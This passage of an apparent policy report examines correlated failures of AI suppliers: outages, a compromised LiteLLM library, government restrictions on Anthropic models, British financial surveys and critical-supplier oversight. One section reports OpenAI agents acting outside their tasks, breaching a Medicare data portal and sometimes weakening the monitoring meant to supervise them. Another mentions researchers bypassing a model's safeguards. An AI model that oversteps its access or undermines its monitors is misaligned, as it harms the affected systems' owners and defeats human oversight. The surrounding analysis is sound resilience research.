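Google's Gemini might have been a better fallback, because Google reported no outage. However, some Gemini users had slow or failed responses, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that companies should use several models and prepare fallback procedures. Using several models would have helped that morning only if at least one of them kept working. A wholesaler with a simple ordering formula, or a clerk who knew how to place an order, could have kept ordering without any model.

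### A compromised library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application send requests in one format to models from many developers. Companies use it partly to make switching models easier, but they then share a dependency on the library itself. It often handles the access keys for each model, which makes it a valuable target for thieves.

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM library that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The library's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner that the project used to check its code. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

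The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, but a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. A company could return to an earlier version of the library in minutes. Replacing every exposed key takes longer, particularly if the company does not know that it uses the library. Wholesaler B, which rents its procurement application, might have had to wait for the application's maker to tell it that the application used the library.

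The attack spread between organisations, from the scanner to the library and then to its users. People carried it out, and no stage required an AI agent to make a bad decision. The attack also reached the training-data layer, where altering a supplier's data might plant the same flaw in competing developers' models.

### Agents that acted outside their task

In the cases described so far, agents were either affected by a failure or not involved. OpenAI has also published cases in which its agents caused the problem. It had published 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

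In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Another case involved Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for other organisations to download. OpenAI has disclosed that agents sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

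Former officials and security experts expect similar accidents in government in the future. They see old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI as possible routes into federal networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

A fallback such as a second model or a paper form can keep a service running during an outage, but the Medicare case shows that it can't stop someone else's agent from entering the service's systems. The portal's owner may not have been a customer of the agent's developer, so a list of the owner's AI suppliers might not have revealed the risk. Ordinary security measures, such as strict limits on what each account can reach, would help more.

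Neither breach is known to have spread from agent to agent. Hugging Face is still a worrying target because many organisations download models from it. If an agent or an attacker altered a popular model there, every organisation that downloaded it afterwards could receive the same fault.

Many copies of one agent could also overreach in the same way in different places. The cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June may reflect a flaw shared by the agents of that period, but it could equally reflect heavier use or a more thorough search of the records for those months.

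### Nineteen days without two models

A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

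The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The suspension was therefore much broader than the order itself. Anthropic's other models remained available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. It was concerned that hostile users could also bypass the protections, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a widely used model. The order was separate from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic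 as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove put at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5.
- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide through its own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

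For most customers, the easiest fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, but they first had to find where they were using the suspended models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for connections inside sales software, programming tools and autonomous agents. Some connections automatically adopt the newest model, so a company could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the model's first three days without deciding to. The firm also advised companies to check the substitute against their own validation procedures, customer commitments and data-handling rules.

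The research firm Gartner advised customers to choose a fallback model according to the risk of each task, and not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to another of its models. Wholesaler A might let any competent model draft emails, but retest its sanctions-checking agent with a substitute model before letting it clear orders.

Open-weight models were another option, especially for users outside the United States. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described programming models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as possible replacements, though two of the releases were under way before the order. Advice and product launches do not show how many customers switched, how long switching took or what stopped working.

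The restored Fable 5 also differed slightly from the version customers had lost. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its agent on Fable 5 in early June would therefore have had good reason to test it again in July.

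The episode clearly shows that a legal decision can cause a correlated failure. It is weaker evidence of how much damage such a decision would do, because older models remained available and the affected ones were three days old, so few organisations could have retired their previous arrangements. An order covering every model from one developer, after customers had relied on them for two years, would be a much harder test.

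Access to AI agents can also depend on the private owner of the data centre they run in. When SpaceXAI leased its Memphis data centre to Anthropic, Elon Musk reserved the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. There is no sign that Musk has used this right, but if he did, Anthropic's customers could lose service because of a contract they have not seen.

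### Correlated failures and missing cascades

The cases differ in how the failure spread and what still worked.

| Case | How the failure spread | What still worked | Role of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One update reached many computers | Computers that had not received the update | None |
| AWS, 2025 | A cascade between automated systems, which then cut off customers | Running servers and copies in other regions | Not the cause |
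| OpenAI, March to July 2026 | Several products shared internal systems | Other developers' models | Victims |
| 3 September 2026 | Unconfirmed, possibly through a shared data centre | Gemini, for at least some users | Victims |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen access led from one project to the next | Earlier versions of the library | Not the cause |
| Medicare and Hugging Face, 2026 | No known spread between agents | Not an outage | Cause |
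| Anthropic restrictions, 2026 | One order affected every customer of two models | Older Claude models and rival models | Victims |

None of these incidents was a cascade through AI agents like those Xie and colleagues produced in the laboratory, where the next agent adopted the previous one's false belief. The AWS failure was a cascade, but between conventional programs. Cursor stopped because its suppliers did, so the failure spread a single step down a supply chain. Correlated failure, however, has clearly happened, with triggers ranging from a routing change to a government order.

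This is only weak evidence that cascades through agents are rare. Companies still give most agents limited authority, so a bad decision has had few chances to spread. Many cascades would also be hard to recognise from outside. If one company's forecasting agent sent a wrong forecast to another's buying agent, the public record might mention only a shortage of infusion sets.

Even serious incidents can stay hidden for months, as the Medicare breach did. If each failure that cascaded through agents had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 5% chance that none had become public after 28 such failures.

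Disclosure is better for some failures than others. AWS has committed to publish a summary of every failure that broadly and significantly affects customers, and to keep it available for at least five years. In its outage reports, OpenAI explains many technical causes but often says only that "some users" had problems. A regulator needs to know what share of requests failed, which customers depended on them and for what.

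Public complaints cannot fill this gap. On 3 September, more than 35,000 people in the United States and 2,800 in India reported problems with ChatGPT, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026). These figures include only people who complained, so they omit automated agents. They also give equal weight to a student who lost a chat and a hospital that lost its ordering system.

Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for the September outage. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates the outage to June 2024 and mentions a possible link to Microsoft's cloud. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) adds Gemini to the list of failed services. AI wrote both summaries. A researcher who counted entries without reading them would find two large outages, two years apart, instead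 of one.

Rates are even harder to establish than counts because neither the total number of tasks nor the number of unnoticed cases is available. OpenAI's 19 published cases would mean a rate of one per million if its agents had carried out 19 million tasks, but one per billion if they had carried out 19 billion. The 19 cases also cannot show that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than those of a developer that publishes nothing.

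Records of failures in the manual processes that agents replace are no more complete, because few human errors make the news. Incident reports can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not whether agents have made it more common.

Governments could not determine the effects of an outage from suppliers' logs alone. For example, OpenAI can record that a request from a procurement application failed at 7.43 a.m., but only the wholesaler knows whether a clerk placed the order by telephone instead or a hospital ran short.

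## Surveys and counts of who depends on which suppliers

Only the users of an AI system know what stops when it fails. Regulators therefore ask users in advance which suppliers they rely on, what for, and whether they could manage without those suppliers. The answers are useful but incomplete, because a firm can report only the dependencies it knows about.

### The British survey of October 2026

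The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. The latest results are in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. The main percentages are described in similar terms but are shares of different totals.

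| Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 86% use AI | Responding firms |
| 80% have AI agents, and 2% have agents with broad autonomy | Firms that completed the full survey |
| 39% come from third parties | Reported AI systems |
| 53% come from third parties | AI systems that firms rate as highly material |
| 79% are with the three largest providers | Reported cloud and computing relationships |
| 35% have a tested exit plan | Critical cloud relationships that are hard to replace |

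According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey use agents to support decisions, 46% have agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% have agents that need a person's approval for some actions. Only 2% have agents that can start and complete actions with little human involvement. These shares add up to 150%, so many firms belong to more than one group, and the 80% includes firms that also have agents that carry out actions.

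Two percent of 105 firms is two firms. Even if the 105 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be as high as 7%. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about only the participating firms. A count of firms also ignores their size, though two large banks with autonomous agents would matter far more than two small brokers.

Most of the agents do office work or write code. No more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This fits the Bank's judgement that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions. However, a coding agent with no authority to make payments may still write the software that makes them, so these figures alone cannot establish how much such functions depend on agents.

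Third parties supply 39% of all AI systems but 53% of the highly material ones, so a bought system is about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material. Two years earlier the two were about equally likely, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In that earlier survey, third parties supplied 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, almost twice the average for all business areas.

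A few large users heavily influence these figures. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of respondents reported ten or fewer (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If those ten firms had bought only 10% of their systems, the other firms would have had to buy 61% of theirs to produce the overall figure of 39%. A regulator worried about smaller banks would need separate figures for them.

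Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. While 77% of respondents said they knew their in-house systems in depth, only 24% said this of bought ones, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract may promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time without naming the cloud it runs on. Wholesaler B has never chosen a model, so it could answer every question honestly and still leave out the model developer its purchasing depends on.

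### Why 2024 is a poor baseline

Several figures rose between the two surveys, but the Bank and the FCA warn that the respondents and the scope changed. In 2024, 118 firms responded, 50 of them British banks. The 2026 group was two-thirds larger, so the extra firms alone could account for a higher total.

The unit of counting also changed, from use cases in the 2024 survey to AI systems in the 2026 results. If a bank buys one assistant and uses it to summarise complaints, draft letters and search its own rules, that could count as three use cases or one system.

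This partly explains why the share of highly material systems could fall from 16% to about 7% while their number rose. For both to be true, the total number of systems must have more than doubled. Firms may have added many minor tools or started listing tools they had previously left out.

The shares held by the largest suppliers are also hard to compare across the surveys. In 2024, firms named up to three providers each for cloud, models and data, and the top three cloud providers received 73% of cloud mentions. The 79% in 2026 covers computing as well as cloud services. The 2024 figure was also lower than the one for 2022, so the three surveys do not show a steady rise. The trend for models was clearer, at least up to 2024, as the top three developers' share of mentions rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024.

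In 2024, 2% of use cases made fully autonomous decisions, and in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The percentages match by coincidence and can't be used to tell whether autonomy has stayed the same, because the first is a share of use cases and the second is a share of firms. A bank with 50 AI uses, one of them an autonomous agent, would score 2% on the first measure but count as a "yes" on the second.

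### Measuring concentration

The share of the top three suppliers is simple to calculate but leaves out how they divide the market among themselves. Economists often use the Herfindahl index instead, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares. If three suppliers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the customers, the index is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Dividing one by the index gives 2.6, so this market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equally sized suppliers. Some competition authorities calculate the index from percentages instead of fractions, which turns 0.38 into 3,800. If every customer has one supplier, the index is also the chance that two customers picked at random share a supplier. That makes it a natural starting point for studying correlated failure, and Kohli used it in the simulated stock market.

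The British figure of 79%, the combined share of the three largest providers, is not enough to calculate the index. If those three had equal shares and all the others were tiny, the index would be 0.21, equivalent to 4.8 equal suppliers. If one of the three held nearly all of the 79%, the index would be 0.62, equivalent to 1.6 equal suppliers. Regulators could publish the index for each layer without naming any firm's supplier.

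Even a precise index can mislead if it covers only direct suppliers. Suppose hospital wholesalers buy from three model developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The developers with 50% and 20% run their models on Cloud One, and the developer with 30% uses Cloud Two. Both clouds buy their chips from one designer.

| Layer counted | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
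|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Clouds beneath the models | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Chip designers | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A survey covering only models would find no supplier with more than half the market, yet an outage at Cloud One would stop 70% of the wholesalers' agents. The chip designer has an even larger share, but its failure would take effect more slowly because chips already installed would keep working. The index cannot measure this difference in timing.

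A count of supplier relationships also treats them all alike. One firm may keep a second cloud as a backup, while another needs two clouds at once because its data is in one and its AI agents run in the other. Both firms report two relationships, but an outage at either cloud stops the second firm.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a smaller survey of concentration among these layers. Members of the consortium, a public-private forum, surveyed their professional network and found that concentration arises mainly in models and computing, where there are few alternatives. They also found that firms increasingly rely on software rented as a finished service. The supplier of such software usually chooses the model, so a bank may be unable to replace the model without replacing the whole application. Surveying members' own contacts is a good way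 to find such problems, but it cannot show how common they are.

### The Cambridge survey

A broader survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), shows which developers financial organisations use. It covers 628 organisations: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities.

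Among financial firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google, 35% from Anthropic and 15% from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The shares add up to more than 100% because firms could name several developers, so they cannot be used directly to calculate a Herfindahl index. At least 33% of the firms must have used models from both OpenAI and Google.

That overlap may or may not make firms safer. A bank has a fallback if it can move its sanctions checks from one developer's model to the other's, but if it uses one model to read invoices and the other to approve them, either supplier can stop its payments.

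The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. AWS was the most common, used by 46% of the firms and 55% of the AI vendors. Surveys rarely show which clouds a firm's vendors use, as this one does. Suppose a bank avoids AWS but buys from three AI vendors, each with a 55% chance of using it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, but the bank's own list of cloud suppliers would not include AWS. The 91% figure assumes that the vendors chose their clouds independently and resemble those in the survey.

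Regulators depend on suppliers in similar ways, though less heavily. Forty-eight per cent of the authorities used OpenAI's models. Another 24% used no foundation models (large general-purpose models), and 46% used no cloud. In a long outage, some supervisors could lose their own AI tools just as banks began reporting problems. They would need a way to collect those reports without the tools.

The Cambridge survey found agents at 52% of financial firms, with 29% still running pilots and 23% further along. The figure for Britain was 80%, and the difference probably has more to do with who answered and what they counted as an agent than with a British lead. Partner organisations helped distribute the Cambridge survey, so it may have attracted firms already interested in AI. It averaged about four respondents in each of 151 jurisdictions, so it cannot measure concentration in any one country's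 banks.

Both surveys also collected opinions about risk. In Britain, 40% of respondents rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. In the Cambridge survey, 43% of authorities were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of firms. This gap is reasonable, since a bank sees its own contracts while an authority has to consider what happens if many banks rely on the same suppliers. However, respondents' level of concern is not evidence of how fragile the system is.

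### What the British government uses

Researchers can use public spending records to count suppliers without questionnaires. An analysis by the technology magazine Computer Weekly, reported by The Next Web (2026), found that 95% of central and local public bodies bought services from the largest cloud companies in 2023/24. Including software that runs on those clouds raised the figure to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations.

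The increase of four percentage points covers most of the organisations that had looked independent. Of 1,100 organisations, about 55 bought nothing directly from these companies, but roughly 44 of those depended on them through other software. Only about 11 had neither kind of dependence. These figures measure, in real organisations, the same problem as the cloud missing from wholesaler B's supplier list.

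In spending data, a council that rents cloud space for one website counts the same as one that keeps its social care records there. The data also predates most government use of agents.

Researchers can also identify suppliers from technical records. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined email mailbox and gateway records for 19 government departments and 10 councils, and found heavy reliance on American providers. Email matters because staff may need it to organise the fallback when other systems fail. For example, a hospital that loses its ordering software and its email in the same outage would need its suppliers' telephone numbers on paper.

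The evidence on AI models is narrower. In November 2026, Computer Weekly reported that ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools relied on American models, citing the office's answer to a freedom-of-information request. The Cabinet Office coordinates the British government, so its tools could affect many departments. But a count of tools gives equal weight to a drafting aid and a system that sorts urgent cases, and this one does not show whether the ten tools depend on one developer or several.

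An outage at one American developer need not affect another, but the American government can restrict access to both. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised this risk in July, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited the American restrictions on Anthropic's models and later limits on access to OpenAI's latest ones, and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology.

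The Cabinet Office also ordered an estimate of what it would cost to lose frontier models, the most capable ones available. Any such estimate will depend heavily on how the analysts value the loss. One simple method is to count the working time a tool saves. The US State Department, for example, estimates that its chatbot saves each person about two hours a week on average, so 1,000 users would lose about 2,000 hours a week without it. This is a fair measure for a chatbot that helps people write, because they can still write without it, but it would be far too low for an agent that had replaced everyone who knew how to do the job.

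The estimate also needs to account for what departments could realistically use instead. Losing the newest model may do little harm if an older one does the work almost as well. The harm would be much greater if every American model became unavailable at once, and would then depend on whether departments could run open-weight models on computers they control.

### Control, choice and exit plans

The technology trade body techUK argues that buying from abroad need not be a weakness. In a November report on finance, *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend*, it wrote that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", as Wraight reported. On this view, firms need to be able to use the technology, control how they use it and choose between suppliers.

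There is a good case for this. A British model could fail as easily as an American one, and if every bank had to use it, concentration would rise. A small domestic supplier might also have less money for security and spare capacity. But techUK represents companies that sell technology, and a choice of suppliers protects a bank only if the bank can switch between them. In its earlier report *Agents of Change* (2026), techUK called on suppliers to be more open and on financial firms to keep mapping their dependencies and planning for substitutes.

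The British survey suggests that much of this work remains to be done, since only 35% of the critical cloud relationships that firms would find hard to replace have a tested exit plan. The other 65% may have an untested plan or none. The tests themselves may also differ greatly, as a test could be anything from a discussion around a table to running a live service on another cloud for a day.

Surveys should ask about exit plans and fallbacks separately, because they solve different problems. A bank might need a year to move its records to another supplier after its current one raises prices or a government restricts access. An exit plan covers that move, but it would be of little use in an outage that lasts an afternoon. The bank would then need a fallback, such as a second system that is already running or staff who can do the work by hand.

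Evidence on switching times is weaker. *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds* (Blake, 2026) describes research by the firm Futurum in which only 2.9% of enterprises could move critical cloud workloads to another provider within 30 days. Red Hat, which promoted the study, sells software for running applications on different clouds, so it benefits if customers worry about switching. The headline also overstates the finding, because an organisation that needs 60 days to change clouds may have other ways to keep its most important services running. A switching time of more than 30 days would still be troubling for a hospital supplier with 19 days of stock.

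Exit plans that work for one firm at a time may fail when many firms use them at once. Suppose three suppliers have market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the largest goes offline. If all its customers followed their plans, the other two suppliers would have to double their combined capacity. Each customer could have tested its plan successfully because it was the only one moving that day. Someone would have to add up all the plans to find the shortage, and regulators are better placed to do that than any one firm.

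### Staff for a manual fallback

Many fallbacks depend on people, and it is harder to tell from a list of suppliers which people remain. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a person involved in every AI task was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said. He would let agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had sound risk management, a thorough analysis of its networks and a separate protected zone within them.

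Those conditions would limit the harm a faulty agent could do, but they would not keep the work going if the agent stopped. Rojas was talking about reviewing agents' work, which is easier than doing it. A reviewer can check a completed form in a minute, while filling it in from the original documents may take twenty. An agency that no longer has enough people to review the work is unlikely to have enough to take it over.

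This was one official's remark at a conference, so it does not show how many agencies are in the same position. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people involved. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions, but only 42% of authorities, were also concerned about the loss of human oversight and about "collective forgetting", in which an organisation gradually loses the knowledge to do its own work.

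A firm can estimate how much work its remaining staff could do if its agents failed. Suppose wholesaler A's agents place 600 orders a day, and three clerks can each place 40 by hand, for a total of 120, or 20% of the normal load. After a five-day outage, 2,400 orders would be waiting. If the agents then worked at one and a half times their usual rate, they would need eight days to catch up. Hospitals might barely notice the outage if the clerks knew which 120 orders were most urgent each day. Otherwise, the clerks could spend the first morning on less urgent orders, such as paper towels.

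The clerks could also be a shared dependency. If nine wholesalers have all reduced their purchasing teams and plan to hire temporary staff in an emergency, they may call the same agencies at the same time. Members of the Bank of England's AI forum similarly suggested that a shortage of people who can run and oversee AI systems could itself be a systemic problem.

Future surveys could test whether firms have a fallback by asking what share of a normal day's work their staff could complete without AI, and when they last did so. A firm that answered "half" would have a credible fallback if its staff had done this last month, but would be guessing if they had never done it.

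## How financial regulators designate suppliers and test for shared failure

Besides asking firms whether they have a fallback, financial regulators can oversee a shared supplier directly and make firms work through an invented failure together. Britain and the European Union have both put groups of suppliers under oversight, and the Bank of England plans to include advanced AI in a stress test in 2027. In a stress test, organisations work through a severe scenario to show whether they would cope.

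### How Britain designates a supplier

A critical third party is a supplier that authorities formally place under oversight because many regulated firms depend on it. In Britain, the Treasury, the finance ministry, designates these suppliers under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It may do so only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. It must also consider how important the services are to essential activities and how many firms use them.

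This test is based on the consequences of a failure, not its likelihood, so a cloud company with an excellent record can be designated. The Treasury told Parliament that designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality, security or reliability, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*:

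1. A financial regulator usually recommends a supplier. This can be the Bank of England, its banking and insurance supervisor (the Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA) or the FCA.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond.
3. Within another three months, the Treasury makes a decision and tells the supplier which of its services are material.

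The Treasury then names the supplier in regulations. It designates a particular legal entity within a corporate group, so it has to identify the right one.

A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It may also have to warn regulators about planned technology changes, resourcing problems and outages that are just beginning, according to Out-Law's *'Critical third parties' face UK financial services regulation from 2025*. It must give its financial customers the results of its resilience tests, which Kennedys' *Strengthening operational resilience* describes as a significant cultural shift for technology companies. Claims Journal (2024) reported that regulators can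 order a review of a supplier's internal workings, similar to those they already order at banks.

These duties would fill some of the gaps in the surveys. A bank that has only a contract promising 99.9% availability would learn how the cloud company performed in recovery drills. But the oversight covers only services to the financial sector. A hospital wholesaler on the same cloud might benefit from more reliable equipment, though the regulators have no duty to check whether it can still order infusion sets.

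The Treasury designated the first four companies in July 2026 and five more in November, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

| Company | Main service to financial firms | Designated in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud | July |
| Google Cloud | Cloud | July |
| Microsoft | Cloud | July |
| Oracle | Cloud | July |
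| BlackRock | Investment management software | November |
| Bloomberg | Market data and trading software | November |
| Bottomline | Payment software | November |
| Broadridge | Trade processing | November |
| Form3 | Payment processing | November |

Some of the November companies run their software on clouds, so the list now covers both cloud providers and their customers. Form3 says it runs its payment service on several clouds at once so payments can continue if one fails. Regulators who oversee both groups can check such a claim with both the company and its cloud providers.

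The Treasury found that more than 65% of British organisations relied on the four cloud companies for their infrastructure, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That figure measures concentration among organisations in general, but the legal test requires the Treasury to judge something closer to how many payments would stop if one of the four went down.

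### The European Union's longer list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. It requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Three European agencies, which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, used these registers to choose suppliers for designation, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes. ("ICT" stands for information and communications technology.)

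The agencies must weigh four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* summarise:

- how much a large-scale failure at the supplier would disrupt the financial system
- how important the firms that rely on it are to that system
- how heavily firms rely on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
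- how easily firms could replace it

The reference to subcontractors suits AI agents because many banks may depend on a model's developer only indirectly, through rented compliance software. Regulators can find this link in the registers if the banks have recorded their suppliers' suppliers correctly. But most British firms rely on suppliers' assurances about the AI they buy, and European firms may have the same difficulty.

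The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. It also includes Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list therefore extends further down the supply chain than Britain's, to telecoms networks and data-centre owners.

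European overseers can demand documents, inspect a supplier's premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that does not cooperate, but the supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the service. This threat would be difficult to carry out against a dominant cloud company, because forcing hundreds of banks to leave at once could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

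Some of the designated companies are European subsidiaries of American groups. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control designating a subsidiary gives European regulators. The AWS failure of 2025, which began in Virginia but also affected customers elsewhere, illustrates the problem. A European overseer would need the subsidiary to explain, and perhaps change, systems that its parent runs in the United States. British regulators face the same difficulty, although they have signed an agreement to share information with the European agencies.

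Europe also has better data on incidents. Its first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures at financial firms to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This justifies close attention to suppliers, but it doesn't show how often failures are shared, because a supplier can fail one customer without affecting the rest. To measure correlated failure, the agencies would need to group the incident reports by supplier and hour, then count how many firms each fault hit. On 18 March 2027, British regulators will begin collecting reports on incidents and third-party arrangements under new rules, and they expect these reports to help them choose future candidates for designation.

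### Why no specialist AI developer is on either list

Neither Britain's list of nine companies nor the EU's list of November 2025 includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models, but regulators designated them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. The British government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names the companies but not the services that count as systemic. A bank that uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the oversight covers the model.

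Regulators who oversee only cloud providers would miss many of the faults that have stopped AI services. Most of OpenAI's outages between March and July 2026 began with its own changes or automated systems. Even complete knowledge of the data centres that run ChatGPT would not have warned a regulator of a bad routing change.

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, has pressed for faster action. The British rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no suppliers until the first designations 18 months later, although the Treasury's own process should take six months. In November 2025 a minister told the Committee to expect a first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025). The Committee's January 2026 report called on the Treasury to designate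 the major AI and cloud providers, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI.

The Bank rejected that description in a letter from its deputy governor, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year. It acted in July, but only on the cloud half of the recommendation. It also told the Committee it meant to designate "only a small number" of suppliers.

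Meg Hillier, who chairs the Committee, welcomed the July designations and said the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the Committee wants the government to monitor this closely. The trade body UK Finance noted in a summary of the Bank's July assessment that frontier AI providers were already among the shared suppliers that concerned the Bank. It told its members that designation "is not the boundary of what matters".

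The Treasury has a reasonable case for waiting to designate a model developer. Few British financial firms use agents to make payments or execute trades, so losing one developer's models might seriously inconvenience firms without threatening the financial system. Firms can also move some tasks to another model within hours. If the Treasury designated a developer before the legal test was met, it would be stretching the law.

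But the process takes six months, and dependence on a model can grow faster than that, especially where software automatically adopts the newest version. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to start gathering evidence on the largest developers now and agree in advance what level of use would trigger a recommendation. For example, the trigger might be a tenth of the country's payments by value passing through agents that call one developer's models.

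A designated developer would have to warn regulators about major changes and share its test results, which could help banks prepare for a model update, but it would still have to obey orders from its own government. If Anthropic had been a critical third party in June 2026, British banks might have received clearer information about the American restrictions, but they would have lost both models anyway.

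### What a stress test measures

Oversight can reveal a supplier's weaknesses, but the effect of a failure depends on how its customers respond. An operational stress test measures this effect and has three parts. The scenario is what fails and for how long. The tolerance is the most disruption to a service that can occur before the harm becomes unacceptable. The pass condition is what a firm must show, such as that it can keep disruption within the tolerance using only its existing fallbacks.

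British banks and insurers must already set such tolerances for their important services and test themselves against severe but plausible scenarios. For example, Bank A might use agents to check urgent payments for signs of crime:

- **Scenario:** at 9 a.m. on a busy day, the model's developer withdraws it for 24 hours.
- **Tolerance:** every urgent payment must leave by 5 p.m.
- **Pass condition:** the bank meets the deadline with its present staff and systems.

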